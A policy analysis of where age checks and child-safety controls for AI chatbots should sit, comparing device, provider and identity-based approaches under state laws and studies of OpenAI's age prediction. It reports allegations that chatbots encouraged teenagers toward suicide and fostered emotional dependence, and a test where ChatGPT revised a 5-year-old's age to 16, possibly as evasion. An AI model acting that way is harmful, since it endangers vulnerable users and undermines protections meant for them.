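# Where protective controls for AI products should sit: device, provider or identity

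## What has to be decided, and where can each step happen?

AI chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. Some, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are general-purpose assistants. Others, such as those offered by Character.AI and Replika, are companion chatbots, which play a friend, romantic partner or confidant. Protective controls are meant to keep both kinds from harming users, especially children. They include age checks, limits on what a chatbot will discuss, and crisis-line referrals for users who seem to be in danger. Lawmakers disagree about who should run these controls, though few dispute that they should exist. The options are the company behind the phone or operating system, the company that offers the chatbot (its provider), or whoever checks the user's identity.

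The harms at issue are mainly sexual content, encouragement of self-harm and emotional dependence. Reuters reported in 2025 that Meta's internal policies let its chatbot hold "sensual" conversations with minors (Tech Policy Press, *When Age Assurance Laws Meet Chatbots*, 2025). Megan Garcia sued Character.AI in October 2024, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide following months of conversations with one of its chatbots. Adam Raine, a California teenager, died in 2025 after what state lawmakers call coaching by ChatGPT. They named a 2026 bill, SB 1119, "Adam's Law" after him. The bill also covers manipulative replies that foster reliance and isolate a child from friends and family, according to *A Victory for Children* (Office of Senator Steve Padilla). In October 2026 eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Their accusations include that the company builds dependency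 and does too little to find out whether its users are children (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026).

Much of this is still allegation. Moen (2026), in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, reviewed the dockets for an app maker's website and found no court that had held a chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. Garcia's case ended in a settlement. The research is also at an early stage. In *AI Chatbots* (2026), JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission, describes growing evidence that chatbot use is associated with emotional harm in both adults and minors, but little evidence that it causes such harm across a population. The commission favours legislating anyway, because the worst harms are extreme and companies' voluntary promises have not prevented them. Sixteen states had passed chatbot laws by the end of July 2026. A 2025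 Pew survey that JCOTS cites found that 64% of American teenagers used chatbots and 28% used them almost daily.

### Assessing, signalling, applying, noticing

Garcia wanted companies to keep under-18s out altogether. She told a Senate subcommittee, "don't make it 12+ in your app store: have proper age verification," according to Transformer's *Child safety vs privacy*. But giving an app an age rating, checking a person's age and refusing to serve that person are separate steps, and different companies can take them.

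*Assigning Responsibility for Age Assurance* (Winecoff and Cooper, 2026), written for the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, separates age assurance into three steps. Someone has to assess the user's age from evidence, signal the result to the service, and apply the protections or restrictions for that age. The signal may be a birth date or only a range, such as "13 to 17". A provider can do all three steps itself. Alternatively, a parent can enter a birth date while setting up a phone, and the operating system then passes an age range to the chatbot's app, which switches to its teen settings. A specialist age-checking company can also examine a selfie and send the provider a yes or a no.

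Applying protections also means choosing between blocking a young user and serving that user differently. Rescorla, Arnao and Cooper (2026), in *Age Assurance Online*, call the milder option "safer defaults" and place most uses of age checks on AI chatbots in that category. A teenager has less reason to get around a setting that leaves the product usable. The choice affects who can apply the protection, because any system that can switch an app off can block it, but serving a user differently requires control over individual features. Winecoff and Cooper point out that operating systems and app stores can only allow or refuse a whole app, so they cannot leave homework help on while turning romantic roleplay off.

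Chatbots are harder to screen than websites. Someone can label a pornographic site's library in advance, but a chatbot has no content until the user types something, so Tech Policy Press concludes that nobody can screen it beforehand. Controls that protect children therefore have to work on the reply as the model produces it.

A fourth job, noticing danger in a conversation and responding to it, does not require knowing the user's age. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) explains that state law already requires companion chatbot operators to maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content for every user, including a referral to a crisis service when someone expresses suicidal thoughts. Break reminders every three hours and measures against sexually explicit material are required only for users the operator knows are minors. The duty that covers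 every user affects many people. According to Transformer, OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its users in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent.

Age can matter again at the response step. SB 1119, as the legislature passed it, provides for notifying a parent in some emergencies, which requires knowing that the user is a child and which adult is the parent. But detecting an emergency depends on reading what the user and the chatbot write, sometimes a good deal of it. Tech Justice Law (2026), a litigation group suing OpenAI over the death of a 15-year-old, Mathias Habib, alleges that three months of philosophical conversations persuaded him that life was suffering and death was freedom. If that account is right, a filter that looks only for explicit talk of suicide might have missed most of what went wrong.

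### Four ways to find out an age

"Age assurance" covers any method of finding out whether someone is above or below a given age. The methods differ in the evidence they use.

- **Self-declaration** accepts what someone types. The website of Jack Daniel's, the whiskey brand, asks visitors for a birth date and believes the answer. A parent who enters a child's birth date on a new phone is also making a self-declaration, on the child's behalf.
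- **Age estimation** guesses from a face or a voice, without establishing who the person is. A user takes a selfie and software judges how old the face looks.
- **Age prediction** guesses from how someone uses an account. A provider might notice that an account with a 35-year-old's birth date asks mostly about ninth-grade homework.
- **Age verification** relies on an authoritative record. A user photographs a driver's licence, or logs in to a bank that has already seen the customer's documents and can vouch for the age.

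Terms for age-checking methods are not settled, which causes confusion. Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies*, use "age inference" for guessing age from behaviour. Rescorla and colleagues use it for looking people up in bank, phone or government records. Transformer calls guessing from behaviour "estimation", a term most specialists reserve for guesses from faces and voices. A claim that "inference" is unreliable or intrusive means little unless the reader knows which method it refers to.

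The methods also differ in timing. Self-declaration, estimation and verification normally happen once, and they describe whoever was at the keyboard or camera at that moment. Prediction has no data to use when an account is new, but it can continue for as long as the account is in use. Lueks and colleagues note that it can therefore detect a younger person using an account that an older person created.

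### Device, provider and identity do different work

People often argue about device, provider and identity as if these were three places to put the same control.

A device-side control runs in the operating system, app store, browser or other software on the user's machine. It can store an age, pass it on, or block an app or a site. A provider-side control runs at the company that offers the chatbot. That company receives the messages and decides how the chatbot behaves, so it alone can change what the chatbot says. (A model that someone downloads and runs on their own computer is the exception, because no provider is involved once it is running.)

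An identity-linked check examines the person, by document, digital ID, payment or phone record, or face, and attaches the result to an account or a digital token. The phone maker can ask for this evidence when the owner sets up the phone, or the provider can ask for it when a user signs up. Rescorla and colleagues point out that the evidence is largely independent of the system's layout, since the party applying the rule usually needs only a yes or a no. A passport check protects people only if another party receives the answer and acts on it.

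So a legislature does not have to choose only one of device, provider or identity. In SB 1119, California's legislature took the age from a signal that the operating system sends and made the provider responsible for the protections.

### A 15-year-old at the family laptop

Suppose a 15-year-old opens a companion chatbot in the browser of a shared family laptop. The laptop has a single user account, which a parent set up, and nobody has turned on parental controls. The site asks for a birth date, and the teenager enters a false one that would make them an adult.

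| Party | Could it know the user is 15? | Could it see the conversation? | What could it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| App store | No | No | Nothing, since nobody installed an app |
| Operating system | Only if the teenager had a separate account with a true birth date | Not in ordinary use | Pass on an age range, or block the site |
| Browser | Only from what the operating system or an account tells it | It displays the text but does not normally assess it | Block the site, or pass on an age range |
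| Identity checker | It can confirm an adult, but may find no document for a 15-year-old | No | Return a yes or a no |
| Provider | Not from the false birth date; perhaps later, from use | Yes | Change the replies, apply teen protections, offer crisis help, close the account |
| Parent | Yes | Only by looking at the screen or the chat history | Create a separate account, turn on controls, talk to the teenager |

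When a child uses a parent's account, an age signal from the operating system is worse than no signal, because it describes the parent and gives the provider what looks like good evidence that an adult is typing. Rescorla and colleagues warn that families often share desktop machines and that, without separate accounts, a minor may have an adult's settings. The browser cannot make up for this, because its maker does not control the sites it opens. Each site has to cooperate, either by labelling itself as restricted or by acting on an age range that the browser sends.

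An identity check would help only partly. Many 15-year-olds have no official document, and Lueks and colleagues note that German law requires one only from the age of 16. Failing an "over 18" check therefore doesn't show that the user is a teenager, because adults who cannot or will not show a document fail it too. And if the parent has already passed the check on an account that stays logged in, the teenager may be treated as an adult when using it.

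That leaves the provider, which has the wrong age on file but is the only company that can see the conversation. If the account is new, the provider has no history from which to predict an age. If the teenager is using the parent's existing account, the history is mostly an adult's, and a change in the pattern may take a while to show. But the provider can respond as soon as the conversation turns to self-harm, even in the first ten minutes, whatever age it has on file. The parent certainly knows the teenager's age but may not know that the conversation is taking place.

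Winecoff and Cooper cite figures from Ofcom, the British communications regulator, in which 90% of parents of 13- to 17-year-olds say their child goes online by mobile phone and 59% say by laptop. They would confine any duties on operating systems to phones, where the benefit is greatest and the software is harder to alter. That is a reasonable way to limit a burdensome requirement. But many teenagers go online by laptop, and when they do, such a rule leaves the provider as the only company with a duty to act.

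### What to ask of any arrangement

Rescorla and colleagues grade age checks on accuracy, resistance to circumvention, availability to the people entitled to pass, and privacy. For deciding where to put a control, these criteria amount to whom it misses, whom it wrongly restricts and who learns what. Accountability must also be a criterion, because an accurate system can still leave nobody responsible for its mistakes.

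In the laptop example, a control can miss a teenager because every machine involved identifies the user as an adult. Tightening the control to catch that teenager wrongly restricts more people, including the parent, who may find the family's account in teen mode and have to prove they are an adult. Every design involves this trade-off. Rescorla and colleagues conclude that no technically feasible system could stop all minors without also blocking large numbers of adults. How many of each error to accept is a political decision, and it should depend on how much the restriction takes away, since an adult loses less by getting a more cautious chatbot for a week than by getting no chatbot.

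What each party learns varies just as much. If the parent shows a driver's licence to an outside checking company, that company learns the parent's name and which service the parent wants to use. Prediction involves no outside company, but it gives the provider a reason to keep and study more of what its users write. Lueks and colleagues rate this risk as strong.

Suppose the control fails and the teenager comes to harm. The parent had correctly entered their own birth date on the laptop, so the operating system passed on an accurate age range for the account's owner, and the provider relied on it. Winecoff and Cooper would still hold the provider responsible, much as a restaurant is responsible for the safety of a meal made with ingredients from someone else's farm.

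## What can a phone, browser or app store control?

Device-side controls are appealing partly because so few companies would have to apply them. Apple and Google run almost all mobile operating systems and app stores, and each company's store offers close to two million apps, according to figures that Winecoff and Cooper collect. By regulating these two companies, a legislature could in principle reach nearly every teenager's phone without pursuing each chatbot maker separately.

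Eric Rescorla, an engineer and co-author of *Age Assurance Online*, reviewed 16 enacted and proposed American measures on device-based age assurance in *How not to mandate device-based age assurance*, a post on his blog Educated Guesswork. The measures use three designs: the device can filter content itself, refuse to install or run an app, or send the app the user's age range and leave the app to act on it.

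### Filtering on the device

Utah's SB 104, which is law, requires a device to find out the user's age during setup and switch on a filter for minors. South Carolina's H.4689, which had not passed when Rescorla wrote, would require the same. Such a filter can block a list of sites, or it can examine incoming content and try to recognise forbidden material, for instance with a nudity classifier.

Most existing filters restrict connections based on where the device is connecting. They have less information about the destination than they used to, because newer browsers and apps encrypt even the site's name. For a chatbot, the address is of little use anyway, because a conversation about algebra and a sexual roleplay go to the same place. A filter that relies on the address can only block both or allow both.

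A classifier would have to read the words on the screen. This is possible because the operating system displays those words, but software on the phone would then be reading everything the user reads. Spotting explicit sexual text might be feasible. To catch the slow persuasion alleged in the Habib lawsuit, the software would have to store and interpret months of conversation. Both filter bills cover only obscene material, not encouragement of self-harm or emotional dependence.

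Rescorla also doubts that a device maker could comply with South Carolina's wording, which describes software that can stop the device from displaying obscene material through browsers or search engines. A computer runs programs from many companies, and its maker generally cannot stop one of them from displaying what it was built to display. Utah's version covers only browsers and search engines that the manufacturer owns or controls, and requires only "commercially reasonable" software. A manufacturer can meet that standard, but the filter then does not affect other companies' browsers.

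### Refusing to install or run an app

An operating system or app store has a record of which apps are on the device and, if somebody has entered it, the user's age. It can compare that age with the app's age rating, which the developer normally supplies, and block the app from being installed or opened if the user is too young.

That may be enough for an app with a single purpose. A companion app built for erotic roleplay can carry an adult rating, and a phone that blocks a 15-year-old from installing it does roughly what most parents would want. General-purpose assistants are harder because the control must still allow or block the whole app. Rescorla's example of a mixed app is the web browser, which opens both pornographic and harmless sites. A chatbot can mix uses even within a single conversation. A student who asks for help with an essay on *Romeo and Juliet* may move on, a few lines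 later, to her own suicidal thoughts. Some chatbots are also features of larger apps. Meta's assistant is part of WhatsApp, so an app-level control would have to block a family's messages to remove it.

Texas and Utah have nonetheless built laws around this design that let parents decide which apps a child may have. MacRumors' *Apple Bringing App Store Age Verification to Texas* (2026) describes what Apple does under the Texas law, SB 2420. Anyone in the state who creates an Apple Account must confirm whether they are 18 or older, and Apple must use "commercially reasonable" methods to establish their age. Users under 18 must belong to a Family Sharing group, which links relatives' accounts. A parent must consent to every download, purchase and in-app transaction, and can withdraw consent later. Existing accounts are not affected, including those held by minors.

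Developers must also rate their apps, receive the user's age category and the parent's consent from the store, and ask for fresh consent after a "significant change", according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026). The Texas model therefore includes an age signal as well as a gate, and a chatbot provider that receives "13 to 15" can use that signal to turn on its teen settings.

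The rule on significant changes fits chatbots poorly. Utah's amended law counts new advertisements or in-app purchases as significant but excludes routine interface changes. A provider can replace the model behind a chatbot overnight without changing the app on the phone, and the new model may be much more likely to flirt. In Texas, the developer judges whether a change is significant.

Texas has been enforcing its law since June 2026 while a constitutional challenge continues. The Supreme Court declined in July to block enforcement, according to ABC News' *Supreme Court won't block state from enforcing age verification law* (2026). A similar law takes effect in Alabama on 1 January 2027. Businesses have until 6 May 2027 to comply with Utah's law and until 1 July 2027 to comply with Louisiana's.

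Asking for consent at least tells a parent that the child wants a chatbot, which the parent of the 15-year-old at the family laptop never learned. But the parent decides once, before the first conversation, and for the whole app. The decision also has no effect on the chatbot's website.

### California's age signal, step by step

California took the third route. Its Digital Age Assurance Act, AB 1043, became law in October 2025 and applies from 1 January 2027. Children can still download apps without a parent's consent, and nobody has to upload photo ID (Engadget, *California enacts age-gate law for app stores*). A second bill, AB 1856, which the governor signed on 10 September 2026, revised the Act. The steps below apply the revised text, as printed in GovBuddy's *AB 1856* (2026), to a 15-year-old who gets a new phone in 2027.

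1. A parent sets up the phone. The operating system has to ask for the birth date or age of the phone's primary user, and the parent types in the child's. Nobody checks the answer.
2. The operating system converts it into one of four brackets: under 13, 13 to 15, 16 to 17, or 18 and over.
3. The teenager downloads a chatbot app and opens it. The developer has to request the age signal, either from the operating system or from the app store, which gets it from the operating system.
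4. The operating system replies through an application programming interface (API), a fixed format in which one program asks another for something. The reply is "13 to 15". The developer does not receive the birth date.
5. The law now treats the developer as knowing that this user is between 13 and 15, even if the developer ignores the signal. The developer has to use that knowledge to comply with whatever other laws protect users of that age.

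The Act provides a user's age range but contains no teen protections of its own. Other laws, such as those on companion chatbots, attach consequences to that information. A developer that receives the age range through its app is also treated as knowing it when the teenager logs in to the company's website from the same phone.

A developer must treat the signal as the primary indicator of age unless its own records contain "clear and convincing information" that the signal is wrong, in which case it must use that information. The Act's examples are things an account holder has told the developer, such as the age of a child who uses a subaccount. The list is not exhaustive, and the Act does not settle whether a statistical guess from months of chat history would count. This matters for chatbot providers because their age predictions will regularly differ from the birth date someone typed into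 a phone.

None of this helps with the family laptop, where the teenager used a browser, because the duty to request a signal arises when someone downloads and launches an app. The Act also states that it creates no liability when someone other than the primary user is using a shared device.

The duty is also very wide, because it falls on developers whose apps have no use for the signal. Rescorla gives the example of a calculator, which works the same for children and adults, but whose developer must still request the signal. He would let developers skip the request if they apply the child protections to everyone, so that only those whose apps treat children differently would have to make it. AB 1856 did not adopt that idea. It bars people from requesting a signal when no law requires them to, but the Act still requires developers in general to request one.

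### What Apple and Google already provide

Winecoff and Cooper note that Apple had started offering age ranges to apps voluntarily. Its main tool is the Declared Age Range API, which gives an app the user's age range instead of a birth date. Apple's *Update on age requirements for apps distributed in Texas* lists three others: a Significant Change API, an age-rating property, and notifications to the developer's server. Together, these tools cover most of what the Texas law requires of developers, including renewed consent.

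Google has a comparable interface for its Play Store, but it was still in beta as the original Texas deadline of 1 January 2026 approached. The law firm FKKS warned in *Countdown to Jan 1 2026* that Google had no equivalent to Apple's test mode, which let developers simulate cases such as a 15-year-old user or a parent who revokes consent.

A platform can lose some goodwill when its age check requires more than a typed date of birth. Winecoff and Cooper cite press coverage of iPhone owners threatening to switch to Android over an Apple age check.

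### Why it matters who types the birth date

Self-declaration of age has a bad reputation because the person answering is usually the person who wants access. But when a parent buys and sets up a child's phone, the parent gives the answer and usually has no wish to make the child look older. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1856* (2026) describes the California system as something parents configure on a device whose main user will be their child.

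Rescorla adds another advantage over ordinary parental controls, which a parent can leave off by doing nothing. Under a law like California's, nobody can finish setup without entering an age, so a parent who wants an unrestricted phone for a child has to enter a false age. Some will, since parents often help their children past age checks. But many families never turn on parental controls because nobody gets round to it, and a compulsory question at setup should reach some of them.

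The advantage disappears if the child sets up the device. California defines the "account holder", who answers the age question, as an adult or the parent of a minor. But it doesn't require proof of either, so a teenager who buys a second-hand phone can claim to be 30.

The age set on a device can also be erased later. Almost every consumer device lets its owner reset it, because people need a way to recover a machine that has stopped working. The age must then be entered again, and this time the child may be the one entering it. Rescorla proposes making the age "sticky", so that once someone has set up a phone for a minor, resetting it requires a passcode that the parent holds. Apple's Screen Time, the parental control system on iPhones, already has a mode like this. Much of the strength of device-based age controls depends on manufacturers turning such a mode on when the age entered is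 under 18, but none of the measures Rescorla reviewed requires this, and AB 1856 did not add the requirement to California's measure.

A lock is less necessary under laws that require evidence of age, such as the Texas law, because the device or store can require that evidence again after a reset. However, adults have to provide evidence too.

### Browsers, desktops and old phones

Chatbots also work in a browser. An app can ask the operating system for a user's age range through an API, but a website has to get it from the browser, and there is no standard way to do so. A browser could send the age range with every request, or a site could ask for it when needed, but browser makers and sites would have to agree on one method. Rescorla thinks the design work is manageable, although standards take time. Someone would then have to require browsers to support the result. Apple could do this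 alone on American iPhones, where every browser has to use Apple's engine, WebKit, but nobody could do it alone on Android or desktop computers.

California considered closing this gap. The California Legislature's *AB 1856*, a fiscal analysis from the spring of 2026, refers to enforcement against browser providers and website operators under a draft of the bill. Under the signed version, the signal goes only to app stores and app developers.

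Websites can already send a signal in the opposite direction. Many pornographic sites send a "Restricted To Adults" label, which a browser or filter can use to block the site for a child. The label suits a site that is entirely for adults, but the provider of a general chatbot would have to label each reply as the model wrote it. A provider that can classify replies accurately enough to do this could give a teenager a different reply instead.

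Desktop computers raise a more basic difficulty because their owners control them. People install programs from many sources, often without an app store, and can reinstall the operating system. The system's maker could try to preserve the birth date across a reinstallation, but Rescorla sees real technical obstacles even for Windows and macOS. He concludes that an age entered at setup can be made to work on phones but probably will not be effective on desktops. Winecoff and Cooper would leave desktops out for the same reason. To make a desktop's controls as hard to circumvent as a phone's, a legislature would have to restrict what software people may run on their own machines, which is a severe restriction to impose for the sake of milder chatbot settings.

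A new age-range interface will not reach a phone that no longer gets software updates. In the figures Rescorla cites, more than 40% of Android devices run versions that no longer receive security updates, and about 4% still run Android 9, released in 2018. Children often inherit old phones, so the problem may be more common among them than these figures suggest. California gives operating system providers until 1 July 2027 to deal with devices set up before 2027. On those devices the system only has to *allow* an account holder to enter an age, while on new devices it has to *require* it. If a parent ignores the prompt on an older phone, the phone has no age to send. Rescorla would instead apply the duty from a device's next substantial software update, which would be slower but possible for providers to comply with.

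Two smaller problems affect even a new phone. First, the laws differ by state, and apps often cannot determine a user's state because only about half have permission to use location. Rescorla suggests that the operating system send the state along with the age range. Second, age ranges go out of date. Alabama's law limits routine requests to one every 12 months, to keep developers from working out a user's birthday, so someone who turns 18 just after a request can spend most of a year in teen mode. The average delay would be six months. Rescorla would keep the limit but let users ask for a new check. California lets developers ask again periodically.

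### The open-source exemption

Volunteers write and maintain many open-source operating systems, including versions of Linux, and anyone may copy and change them. The original AB 1043 made no exception for these systems. It was unclear whether a foundation, a company or individual contributors had the duty to build an age prompt. Some developers, including the makers of the operating system MidnightBSD and the calculator program DB48X, reacted by forbidding use of their software in California.

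Under AB 1856, which is now law, an "operating system provider" no longer includes anyone who distributes "an operating system or application" under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. In *One Step Forward, Two Steps Back* (2026), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, called an earlier draft of this exemption a definite win for open-source developers but found it unclear what would happen when a company builds an open-source system into a commercial product.

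The wording may create a larger loophole. Novaknown's *California's 'Linux Exemption' May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that it exempts any person or entity that distributes an open-source *application*. Microsoft gives away PowerToys, a set of Windows utilities, under an open-source licence, and Google publishes most of Android's source code under another. On a literal reading, both companies could claim to be exempt. The article appeared before the governor signed the bill, but the signed text has the same wording. A court would have good reason to reject the literal reading, since the Act would then regulate hardly anyone. Still, the legislature could have avoided the argument by exempting the software instead of its distributor.

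The exemption spares volunteers a requirement they could not meet, but it leaves a gap, because a teenager's Linux computer does not have to send an age signal. That signal would have been unreliable anyway, since the user can rewrite the operating system.

### Models that run on the user's own machine

All the designs so far assume that a company runs the chatbot remotely. But some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and anyone with suitable hardware can download and run them. The conversation then never leaves the machine, so no provider can predict the user's age, change a reply or notice a crisis. Any control has to come from the device or the person who manages it.

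Network filters can block a site that offers models for download if the site is on their blocklist. Once a model is on the machine, they cannot block conversations with it, because those require no connection. Software that reads the screen could see the conversation, but as Rescorla points out, a device cannot reliably police a program that does not cooperate.

App stores can do more. In most countries, iPhone apps come only from Apple's store, and the program that runs the model is one of those apps. Apple can refuse to install it for a child, and in Texas a parent has to approve it. The block is still all-or-nothing, but here there is no provider that could apply a more selective control.

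The age signal covers local models only in part. A chatbot app that runs its model on the phone appears to fall under California's Act if an app store offers it, and its developer would have to request the signal. The open-source exemption probably does not change that, because it narrows the definition of an operating system provider, not of a developer. If the signal puts the user's age at 13 to 15, the app could load a more cautious model. But someone who publishes only a model's weights seems to have no duty to ask anyone's age, because weights are data for another program to load, and the Act's definition of an application excludes components that a store does not offer to consumers as stand-alone programs.

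On a desktop, the control most likely to work is the old one of giving the child a separate account that cannot install software without a parent's password. Rescorla makes the same point about filters that supervise other programs, which have limited effect unless the operating system also restricts what people can install. The separate account depends on a parent creating it and keeping the password private, and it also stops a teenager from installing a programming tool.

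For now this gap is narrower than it looks. Running a capable model at home takes some technical skill and a fairly powerful computer, and the deaths of Megan Garcia's son, Adam Raine and Mathias Habib all led to claims about company-hosted chatbots. The gap still matters when deciding how strict other controls should be, because a teenager who turns to a local model after a complete ban may lose even the crisis protocol that California requires of companion chatbot operators.

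## What can the chatbot's provider see and change?

The company that hosts a chatbot can see the current conversation, how old the account is, at what hours someone uses it and what that person asked last month. It can change what the user reads by altering the instructions it gives the model or by stopping a reply before it reaches the screen.

Providers use classifiers, models that sort their input into categories, to make decisions based on this information. Age-prediction classifiers, for example, sort accounts by whether the user is probably under 18. A flagged account keeps the provider's teen protections until new evidence or an age check changes the estimate.

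Another kind labels a message or a stretch of conversation by its danger, such as "possible suicide risk", and the response can follow within seconds. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes classifiers that assess text, images and audio in real time, and a router that moves conversations showing acute distress to reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

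OpenAI sends alerts only to parents who have linked their account to their teenager's. If a 14-year-old signs up alone as an adult, no parent is alerted, however alarming the messages are.

### How ChatGPT sorts accounts by age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction on ChatGPT's consumer plans on 20 January 2026. It describes the process in *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) and on its current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*.

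1. A new user gives an age. Anyone who admits to being between 13 and 17 goes straight into the teen version, which OpenAI relaunched in August 2026 as ChatGPT for Teens.
2. For other accounts, a model weighs several signals: the stated age, how long the account has existed, the times of day when someone uses it, patterns of use over time and the general topics of conversation.
3. If the model estimates that the user may be under 18, ChatGPT switches on the teen protections. OpenAI says it also defaults to the safer version when it has too little information or is not confident.
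4. The account stays open. The user receives an email and a prompt to verify their age but can ignore both and carry on in teen mode.
5. An adult who wants the full version back goes to Persona, an outside company, which asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both, depending on the country. If Persona confirms that the user is 18 or over, OpenAI removes the teen protections and stops running age prediction on that account.

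The estimate can change, so an account that has had the adult version for months may still move to the teen one.

TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* reported on adult subscribers who were mistakenly put in teen mode and resented having to prove their age. "Great way to force people to upload selfies," one Reddit user wrote. The article gives no count of such cases. Complaints also give a one-sided picture of the system's accuracy, because teenagers it mistakes for adults have no reason to report the error.

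OpenAI says on its help page that age prediction "is not perfect" but gives no error rate. The most specific figure since the rollout came from The Wall Street Journal in March 2026. At one point, the system was classifying about 12% of minors as adults, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT every week, so that rate would misclassify about 12 million of them. OpenAI replied that its algorithm performs to industry standards and that no such system will ever be foolproof.

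The 12% counts teenagers treated as adults but leaves out adults wrongly placed in teen mode. It is also unclear whether the figure includes teenagers who gave their real age at sign-up. If it does, the error rate among teenagers who lied could be much higher, because the system classifies the honest ones correctly without predicting anything.

### Why a small error rate restricts many adults

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million accounts and minors hold 10% of them. Its age classifier flags 90% of the minors and 5% of the adults. It catches 9 million minors and misses 1 million, but it also puts 4.5 million adults in teen mode. Because adults outnumber minors nine to one, they hold a third of the 13.5 million flagged accounts, even though the classifier misclassifies only 5% of adults.

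The result depends heavily on what share of the product's users are minors. If minors held 30% of the accounts, as they might on a companion app popular with teenagers, the same classifier would correctly flag 27 million minors and wrongly restrict 3.5 million adults. Adults would hold about 11% of the flagged accounts.

A classifier like this usually produces a score, and the provider chooses how high the score must be before teen protections switch on. The table uses the earlier case, where minors hold 10% of accounts, to show how moving that threshold might change the errors. All its percentages are invented.

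| Threshold | Minors flagged | Adults flagged | Minors missed | Adults restricted | Adults as a share of those flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High: flag only clear cases | 70% | 1% | 3 million | 0.9 million | 11% |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 1 million | 4.5 million | 33% |
| Low: flag any doubtful case | 97% | 15% | 0.3 million | 13.5 million | 58% |

Lowering the threshold from high to middle protects 2 million more minors and restricts 3.6 million more adults, or about two adults for each extra minor. Lowering it from middle to low protects only 700,000 more minors and restricts 9 million more adults, or about 13 for each extra minor. Real classifiers also tend to restrict more adults per extra minor as the threshold falls, because the last minors to be found are those who use the chatbot most like adults.

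The 10% share is roughly right for ChatGPT. It had about 100 million weekly teenage users according to the March report, and OpenAI claimed more than 1 billion weekly users in total by September. At that size, every number in the table would be about ten times larger, and a 5% error rate among adults would put about 45 million of them in teen mode.

*A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) provides a real example of the trade-off. The study used a small OpenAI model to identify Reddit posts by 13- to 17-year-olds from the text alone. In a test on 1,000 posts, 95.4% of the posts the model labelled as a teenager's were labelled correctly, but it found only 74.0% of the teenagers' posts. The published figures imply that teenagers wrote roughly three in ten of the test posts, and that the model mislabelled about 1.6% of the others.

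If those rates held across the 100 million accounts, where only one user in ten is a minor, the classifier would catch 7.4 million minors and wrongly flag about 1.4 million adults. About 84% of the users it flagged would be minors, instead of 95%, solely because the mix of users is different. A provider's accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who was in the test. The Reddit figures are also limited because nobody verified the authors' real ages.

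### What a chatbot can tell from the words alone

In *Actions Speak Louder Than Chats* (2026), Figueira, Chamarthi and colleagues at the University of California, Irvine, tested whether chatbots can tell from a conversation that a user is a child, and whether they act on it. They ran 1,050 experiments between December 2025 and January 2026 on ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI and Perplexity.

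The study used prompts written for children aged 5, 7, 9 and 11, with spelling typical of each age, and other sets for teenagers and adults. Some of the children's prompts stated an age, a birthday or a school grade. Others only hinted at the child's age, through a second-grade sum or a question about a video game. A script typed the prompts into each chatbot's public website and asked the chatbot to guess the user's age. Finally, it asked for a short poem about dogs, because a chatbot that had blocked the child would not write one.

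When the child had stated an age, the chatbots judged the user to be under 13 in 93% of cases after a single prompt and 99% in longer chats. They did so in only 19% of cases after a single indirect hint, and in 42% after six hints in the same chat. Accuracy differed greatly by age. After six hints, the chatbots were right in 10 of 15 chats with the supposed 5-year-old and in 1 of 15 with the supposed 11-year-old.

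This is less serious for teen protections than it sounds, because a chatbot that takes an 11-year-old for 14 should still apply them. The chatbots also did much better with the teenage prompts, guessing correctly 78% of the time after one hint and 87% in longer chats. But those hints were fairly obvious, with questions about Advanced Placement exams and the varsity soccer team.

None of the five chatbots blocked any user it had identified as a child. Yet four of the companies' policies barred under-13s, and Google's admitted them only with a parent's consent through a supervised account. Figueira and colleagues suspect "willful ignorance". In one exchange, a user gave a birth date in July 2020. ChatGPT calculated that the user was 5, then changed its answer to 16. That could be evasion, but language models also make such mistakes without any motive, and outside testers cannot easily tell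 the two apart.

A simpler explanation for the lack of blocking is that the model that writes the replies is separate from the software that controls access. A chatbot can write "you're 9" without that software receiving the age. The researchers also worked logged out, in fresh private browser windows, because they would otherwise have needed hundreds of accounts. The provider therefore had no account to restrict and no history from which to predict an age.

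Since then OpenAI has introduced age prediction for accounts and relaunched its teen mode, but tests in autumn 2026 found much the same disconnection. The testers worked for the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews technology for children. AI companies provide some of its funding. The testers registered accounts as adults and then behaved like 13-year-olds. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes about 1,000 messages over a week on starting puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. ChatGPT moved none of the accounts to teen mode. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged this in its replies, but the accounts stayed in the adult version.

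An adult acting as a teenager for a week may not imitate one perfectly, and OpenAI's model also uses signals such as the time of day, which may have pointed to an adult. But interpreting "I am 13" doesn't require a statistical model. A provider could have the chat model report such statements to the system that sets protections, and Figueira and colleagues built a prototype chatbot that acts on age in this way. Such a system would make some mistakes, since a novelist or a parent might type the same words on behalf of someone else, but those users would only get a milder chatbot.

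Less has changed for younger children. The process OpenAI describes only separates users under 18 from adults, so an 11-year-old it identifies as a minor would presumably get a mode built for teenagers.

### Judging age from a voice

Young children often talk to a chatbot instead of typing. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (Stewart, Kraus and colleagues, 2026) tested whether general-purpose AI models can judge age from speech. The researchers gave models from Google, OpenAI and Nvidia recordings of 278 American children aged about 5 to 11 and asked whether each speaker was over 13.

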